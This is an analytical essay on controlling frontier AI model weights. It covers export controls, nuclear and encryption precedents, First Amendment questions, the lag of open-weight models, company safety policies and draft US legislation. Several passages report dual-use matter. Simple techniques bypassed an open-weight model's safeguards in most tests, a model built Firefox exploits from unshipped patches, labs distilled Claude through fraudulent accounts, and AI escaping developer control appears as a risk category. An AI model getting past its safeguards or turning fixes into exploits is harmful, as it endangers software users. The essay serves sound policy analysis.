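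The same difficulty is greater with AI models that find software flaws, because an attacker and a defender can type the same request. China's draft entry on finding vulnerabilities may face it too. The US solution in 2021 was to consider the customer and the purpose, and Anthropic's verification programme for security teams now does much the same.

### Why nuclear controls held for longer

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agreed on which reactors, materials and enrichment equipment to control, and in 1992 added dual-use items such as special steels and precision machine tools.

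These controls kept working after a leak of secrets that would have defeated a control on software. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, from his workplace in the Netherlands. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Libya also needed thousands of working centrifuges, made of unusual materials to very fine tolerances. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later the country gave up its weapons programme, never having had a working enrichment plant.

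Export controls delayed nuclear weapons programs and made them more expensive, but they failed in several cases, including Pakistan and North Korea, which both built nuclear weapons. Still, half a century after India's test, only nine states have them. The controls were helped by the fact that weapons programs needed physical equipment that few companies could make, and the countries where those companies operated mostly agreed to restrict it. Sanctions, inspections and the protection of allies also helped limit the spread.

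Similar conditions explain a few successes outside the nuclear field. Lewis, who is generally scathing about export controls, makes an exception for military jet engines, where the restrictions focused on the know-how needed to build components. Just Security reports that controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays. The most advanced of these machines have come from one Dutch company, ASML.

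### Too little control or too much

William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls when the government relaxed its rules on computers and encryption. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a 2026 column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he argues that too little control lets adversaries acquire military capabilities, while too much cuts a country's own companies off from the sales that pay for their next products. Excessive control also encourages customers to buy or develop alternatives elsewhere, since even an inferior product is better than none. He lists night vision equipment, communications satellites, computers, encryption and semiconductors as cases where this has happened.

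Reinsch thinks both camps in Washington are wrong. He says China hawks see little harm in keeping American technology at home because they assume it will always be the best. Their opponents want to sell it everywhere and make it the world's standard, but ignore how much will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. He argues that leaks mattered less when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it. He expected Anthropic to end the June dispute by strengthening its safeguards, as it did, but doubted that any such fix would be permanent. He would prefer, without much enthusiasm, that the United States advance faster than its rivals.

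The computer case supports him less than his list suggests. In 1998 GAO found that the foreign subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market for high-performance computers and had to follow US rules. The manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. The damage from too much control was still mostly a prediction, though the spread of clusters soon made the controls much less useful. Speed is also a poor defence against theft, since a faster laboratory has better weights to steal. And some of the dangers that companies' thresholds describe, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, are no smaller when the United States is ahead.

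How far the dilemma applies to weights depends on whether customers can find a substitute. The cases differ in this and three other ways.

| Item | Hard to make independently? | Few suppliers? | Hard to copy? | Did states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No, the mathematics was public | No | No | Partly |
| High-performance computers | At first, until clusters | At first | Yes | Partly |
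| Intrusion software | It takes skill but little equipment | No | No | On the text, less on enforcement |
| Centrifuges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Frontier model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Anyone with training in mathematics could write a strong encryption program from published papers, so blocking the export of one American program denied foreigners very little. Nobody can reproduce the weights of a leading model from a paper alone, because producing them takes enormous computing power that only a handful of companies can afford. Before a leak, weights are therefore more like centrifuges than PGP, and guarding them denies outsiders something of real value.

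The comparison with centrifuges fails once a model's weights have leaked. Khan's customers had to make or buy every machine, and each shipment gave the authorities another chance to stop them. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product and can pass on any number of copies. One security failure is therefore far more damaging than one failure to enforce export controls on equipment usually is.

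States also disagree about controlling weights. The United States has no general control on them, China has only a draft, which favours open release, and Chinese developers already publish capable models. One country's control can therefore protect only the advantage its best closed models have over the best models anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The history of centrifuges suggests that the most likely chokepoint is the machinery, which for AI means advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.

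### Are weights speech?

US export law does not currently cover published weights. If the government ended that exemption, a developer could argue that requiring a licence to publish weights violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Bernstein made this argument about encryption.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he could publish them. The department replied that all three needed a licence. He sued and won twice in the district court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him 2–1.

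The Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The judges rejected the government's argument that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, because by that reasoning even "one drop" of function would remove the protection given to speech.

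The panel took its test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. Under that test, a prior restraint can be lawful if it comes with strict safeguards: it may last only for a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that it is justified. The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide an application but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president, and a refused applicant could not go to court.

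The ruling has almost no formal force today. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. On his website, cr.yp.to, he recounts that the government backed away from them at a hearing in 2002 and that the court then dismissed the case as unripe, meaning there was no live dispute to decide. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, describes a government strategy of easing the rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down". Legion's lawsuit over the June 2026 order may leave the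 law on hosted models equally unsettled.

The Sixth Circuit followed Bernstein's reasoning on source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, another case about encryption exports. In 2001 the Second Circuit also agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein, who also questioned the legal basis of the June order, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that this reasoning does not extend to weights. The Bernstein panel protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and it expressly left out object code. He considers weights closer to object code because their main use is to make a machine act, and a skilled engineer can look at billions of them and learn nothing without running the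 model or analysing it by computer.

Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because researchers learn about a model by studying them. He borrows this reasoning from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein allows exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a restriction on weights might interfere with people's right to use a model, though most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

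His position has critics. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security that also published Rozenshtein's, treats language models as pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is more moderate. It doubts that a model's answers are communication from one person to another but accepts that the First Amendment may limit some laws on models and their weights. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because the courts have mostly protected code that people can read. His argument is weaker against a rule that keeps people from using a model at all, since users receive answers in plain language.

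A rule on secret weights also raises less of a free-speech question, because a company that ships an encrypted file to its own data centre abroad is hardly expressing anything to anyone. Requiring a licence to post weights online, however, would affect researchers and developers who want to share their work with the public, as Bernstein did.

Vagle argued in October 2026 that lawmakers need not wait for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. He writes that the answer is unclear, but that any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections either way. These protections would let a licensing law survive if judges later decided that weights are speech, and they would give applicants a fairer procedure even if judges decided otherwise.

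The *Freedman* safeguards suggest what this might require. The government would have to decide by a fixed date, and it could block publication for longer only by persuading a judge that the danger was real. The June order against Anthropic had no end date and left it to others to sue. *Freedman* allows a short delay while a court decides, which is an answer to officials who may object that they can't prove in a few weeks what a new model could do in the wrong hands. With weights, that delay matters most before publication, when a mistake can still be corrected.

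## How long does keeping weights closed delay others?

Keeping the weights of the best models closed currently delays others by roughly three to seven months, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on the market. After that, outsiders can download an equally good model, so this delay is about all that a restriction on weights achieves, whether a company or a government imposes it.

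### How researchers measure the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

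The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It also measures only the past, so it doesn't show when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368 points. Forecasting that date is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated a shrinking gap on one index to a headline forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of three months that day.

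Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate for Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 export order. Within 148 days of Fable 5's release, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher.

Several groups have measured the lag specifically in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May.

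The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had broadly held by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new networks about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners.

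Open-weight models may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, was less far behind in cybersecurity than in general abilities. Its general abilities resembled those of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities resembled those of one from February 2026.

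### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

All these measurements start from the day a closed model becomes available, although its developer may have finished it much earlier. If a laboratory tests a model for two months before release, a measured lag of three months is actually five. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are extremely likely to be much stronger than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has in-house. It adds that Chinese developers keep improving their own scores during the months when American developers are testing their models. Anthropic disclosed one such internal model, "Model 2", in August. A thief who took its weights would gain more than the published figures suggest.

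Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. A model's standing also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch AI places it half a year behind. Filters can also lower a closed model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and Sol on its main index as customers get them, including the fallbacks that take over some requests.

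However, the scores may overstate the lag for an attacker. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, released in July, with the best American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of cybersecurity knowledge. An attacker who can retry without getting caught can make up for some of this unreliability, and retrying is cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

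The two institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which a customer can't do. A criminal has to choose between a strong model that blocks many requests and a weaker open-weight model that answers them. The open-weight model may already be more useful to the criminal, despite the lag.

### What a few months mean in ability

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models improve. One way to convert it uses a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones but some months later, then:

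ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If an open-weight model is 3 months behind the best closed model, the closed model can complete tasks 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, times as long. With a lag of 6.5 months, the factor is about 3.5. If the closed model could complete 24-hour tasks half the time, an open-weight model 3 months behind would complete tasks of about 13 hours at the same rate, and one 6.5 months behind would complete tasks of about 7 hours. The last column of the table uses the doubling time of about seven months that METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

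| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The same lag therefore means a larger gap in ability when progress is fast. If progress speeds up, a company's lead could shrink from six months to three while its models remain nearly as far ahead in ability.

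The calculation assumes steady progress, although models improve in jumps. It also applies lags from a general index and a cybersecurity index to METR's tasks, where the lag may differ. Mozilla fitted METR's data directly and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Combined with Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, that lag gives a ratio of 1.74. Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models was shorter, at 3.9 months, so they would eventually catch up if both trends continued.

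Time horizons are uncertain. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate, a wider margin than the factor of 1.8 for a three-month lag. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The danger of a particular attack also depends on whether the model can finish it, so a model with twice the time horizon is not twice as dangerous.

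### How others catch up without stealing weights

Other developers can catch up through their own research, published methods and distillation. Their own research can produce results quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, about two months after GLM-5.2, and says both use the same base model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, in which developers improve a model's skills through further examples and practice after its long initial training. A developer with a good base model can therefore make large improvements without repeating its most expensive training run.

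Know-how also spreads through papers, conferences and people who change jobs. Developers who start from a published model don't need to rediscover the methods. Singapore's national model and the K2-Think model from the United Arab Emirates, for example, both build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Anthropic has published the most detailed allegations about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the total down:

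| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, coordination of tools |

These figures measure how much the companies asked, if Anthropic identified them correctly, but not how much their models improved as a result. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 17 trillion that a large training run might use. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but it could be very useful in post-training, where a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour considerably.

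There is little independent evidence on how much ability a model gains through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks lend this some support. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn little about the requests Claude refuses, which could explain those results. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into cybersecurity, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

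The measured lag already reflects any help open-weight models have had from distillation. If providers managed to stop distillation, these models might fall further behind, but nobody has shown by how much.

The lag could also change with training methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. Interconnects' later article on GLM-5.3 makes nearly the opposite point, that a need for user data could favour Chinese developers because they release models sooner.

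### Whether a few months are enough

The case for delay is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months later. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. AISI also regards the lag before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare.

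Anthropic has an interest in this account because it sells closed models. Finding a vulnerability does not fix it, and even a fix can help attackers at first. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published in a program's code and when it reaches users' computers. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each.

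The attack was harder than this price suggests. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preparation, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. An early start helps defenders much less if they take weeks to deliver each fix, or if a hospital takes a year to install it. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

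A steady lag also helps defenders even if they can't fix everything in time. As long as open-weight models stay several months behind, defenders with access to the best closed models have better tools than attackers without it. This benefit disappears if someone steals the newest model's weights, and it is small for defenders who never get access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

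A short delay would postpone biological dangers without giving society much time to reduce them. A software company can send out a repair within days, but vaccines, stockpiles and better detection of outbreaks take far longer than six months to prepare. There is also less evidence about how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology than in cyber tasks, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks in the assessment.

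### Can export controls slow the spread?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying AI to others. They concede that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. But they think chip controls have already backfired, because the gap with China narrowed and Chinese developers built cheaper models and gave them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

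Graylin and Rosenwasser expect controls on models to have the same effect. Foreign customers learned from the June order that their access to American AI could end overnight, and competitors quickly took advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as available without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They think China has already shown that a fast-moving industry can work with review before release.

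Their evidence about customers is better than their evidence about the gap. A share of traffic reflects price and convenience as well as ability. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order can explain how the company marketed the model but not why it built it. The gap narrowed in AISI's cyber tests, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average gap on Epoch's general index was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

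Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is also mainly about cutting off customers who use a model over the internet. A ban on hosted access takes away a service those customers rely on and pushes them towards open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft does neither, since a customer in Singapore doesn't notice how well Anthropic guards its servers. A reader can therefore accept most of what Graylin and Rosenwasser say about the June order and still want much stronger security for weights.

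Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious candidate, since everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it.

Chip controls would do little to stop a single attack like the one on Firefox, because almost anyone can rent $1,000 worth of computing power. They could do more against a group that wanted to run thousands of attacks at once, or a developer that needed a large cluster to train the next model. For any given level of ability, this advantage fades over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. After that point, an attacker can get the same ability without stealing weights or using a data centre.

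## Can company controls replace government restriction?

Company controls can do much of the daily work of guarding weights, but they cannot set a minimum that every developer has to meet. Some companies now say this themselves. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation for the most capable models. Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Until Congress acts, companies' own policies provide most of the protection in the United States, and in some ways they suit the job better than export law does.

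### Why companies might be enough for now

A company knows more about its model than any official does. It can test the model during training, watch how customers use it and see which employee opened which file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that even under a law, the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory would probably be an evaluator the laboratory picked.

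But Anthropic has struggled to tell whether its own models crossed its thresholds, and researchers at Amazon found the flaw behind the June order. Companies can also share what they know. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to have them test their models, but it doesn't follow that they alone should decide what to do about the results.

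Companies also act faster than officials can write rules. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, the same month that the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The department then took 18 months to repeal the rule. An order to a single company can be much quicker than rulemaking. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claims that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Rulemaking is slow partly because outsiders can comment on a draft, which is how security researchers stopped a badly written rule on intrusion software in 2015. Outsiders had no chance to comment on the June order to Anthropic, and companies don't have to invite comments when they change their policies.

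Another argument for company controls is that they can set limits by ability and use, while export law sorts people by nationality. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the order would not have stopped an American from questioning the model and forwarding its answers to a foreigner.

This is a strong objection to export law but a weak one to government restriction in general, because Congress could write a law based on capability. Companies sometimes use crude tests too. Anthropic, for example, bans Chinese-owned firms.

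Companies have commercial reasons to guard weights, but they have less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and cause $50 billion of damage to everyone else. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points is worth $100 million to the company and $1.1 billion to society, including the company. If the measure costs $300 million, the company has no commercial reason to buy it, even though the benefit to society is more than three times the cost. This shortfall in companies' incentive to protect weights grows with the harm a model could do to outsiders.

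Amodei hopes that reputation will make up some of the difference, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to get hired, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts people.

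Competition for job candidates is a poor way to improve weight security, because candidates can read a company's safety policy but can't see whether the controls behind it work.

### Where companies fall short

A company can replace firm commitments with plans and recommendations, as Anthropic did in its 2026 rewrite. The United States also gave up its worldwide control on weights, four months after creating it. But an agency normally has to explain why it is repealing a rule and may have to defend the decision in court, whereas Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consulting its trust.

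A company's policy, such as Anthropic's, also doesn't bind its rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Amodei's answer: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Even a law has limited reach. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, notes that Chinese models are entirely beyond US export controls. An American law could at least stop American laboratories from publishing dangerous weights, if it survived a First Amendment challenge.

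Companies also largely judge their own compliance. In September 2026 the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Amodei writes that the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators could check for weaknesses that companies leave out of their public reports. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can choose them and end the arrangement. Each evaluator with an employee's access is also another insider whom a thief could bribe or impersonate, so the evaluators need good security too.

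A company may write exceptions to its own rules that serve its interests. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic excluded many insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against just before it had to meet that standard. Restricting a model may also help a company sell it. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* accuses Anthropic of using its models' cyber abilities to justify wider controls on release when other models can do similar work. It reports that two other Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1 produced findings like those of Mythos when software guided them through each stage of the search.

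This experiment suggests that withholding one model blocks less than it seems to, at least against people who can build such software. It provides no evidence about Anthropic's motives. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

No company can yet, on its own, stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. This is a reason for government to help, which it can do without restricting companies. Officials can provide security clearances and intelligence without gaining the power to switch off a company's models. They would probably want conditions in return, though, because it would be hard to justify spending public money to protect weights that the company could later move somewhere less secure.

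### Could officials misuse the power?

Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, is responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan reports that Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and said the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael also questioned companies that call for regulation, describing them as asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals don't do it first.

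Michael would use export controls to influence how an American company behaves. The encryption controls of the 1990s are an awkward precedent for this because, as Christakis points out, they limited what foreigners could receive but left Americans free to use strong encryption at home. The threat of an export order is effective because the order can cut a company off from its foreign customers and bar its foreign staff overnight, but the threat is just as effective when an official's demand is unreasonable.

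Christakis, a law professor, thinks officials relied on export law in June because nothing else would have worked as quickly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It also exempts informational materials, an exemption Legion cited in its lawsuit. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce something than withdraw it. No US agency has a general power to recall an AI model. On this account, the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and the order singled out foreigners only because export law does.

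Several critics of the order still want the government to have some power to restrict models. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in *Transformer*, accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, grants that export controls can buy time. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he says a proper procedure would need a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The R Street Institute is more hostile, warning that any future administration could use the same method against a company it finds inconvenient, without having to demonstrate harm.

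Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but wants the government to be able to take a model down first and face a quick court challenge afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. Acting first matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights, since the copies could not be recalled later.

### What existing laws require

Nearly all the state and international frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require security measures, such as protecting weights from unauthorised access, but leave much of the detail to the developer.

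California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Anthropic endorsed the bill on the grounds that it would formalise what leading laboratories already did and hold them to it with fines.

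The law does not set a level of security. A company could promise little and still comply, and it could later weaken its framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury, so a laboratory that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt.

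New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. The penalty for a repeat violation can be up to $3 million.

The European Union's rules are more specific. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations do. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, running background checks on staff who could access them and limiting how much data can leave through the systems that use them. Developers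 may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

Under the code, signatories should also report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. The US Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, but compared models by the number of operations used to train them. The European code compares capabilities directly, which fits the exemption's purpose better but is harder to apply.

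Anthropic has signed the code and Meta has refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law, and in serious cases it can order them to withdraw a model from the European market. It can't order an American laboratory to guard a model that it keeps in the United States and never offers in Europe. None of these three laws prohibits a developer from publishing its weights.

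### Anthropic's draft and its rival in Congress

Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. The bill was based on a policy framework from June. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

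The framework's security requirements go further than those in California's law. Developers would have to protect weights, training systems and internal development against outsiders and insiders, with security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would give a government agency detailed documentation on request, regularly test their defences by attacking them, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would have to report stolen weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. They would also have a channel for warning the agency and one another about distillation.

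The framework does not name a security level (SL), so the agency and the developer could disagree about how much security the consequences warranted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes well-resourced states among the likely attackers. If the law required developers to stop such states, Anthropic could not comply today.

Critics focused on how the draft would let the government stop a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

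*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation and override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this problem in its June framework, where it suggested licensing evaluators or assigning them at random.

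Hashim also objects that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim does prefer some parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's rules on company security.

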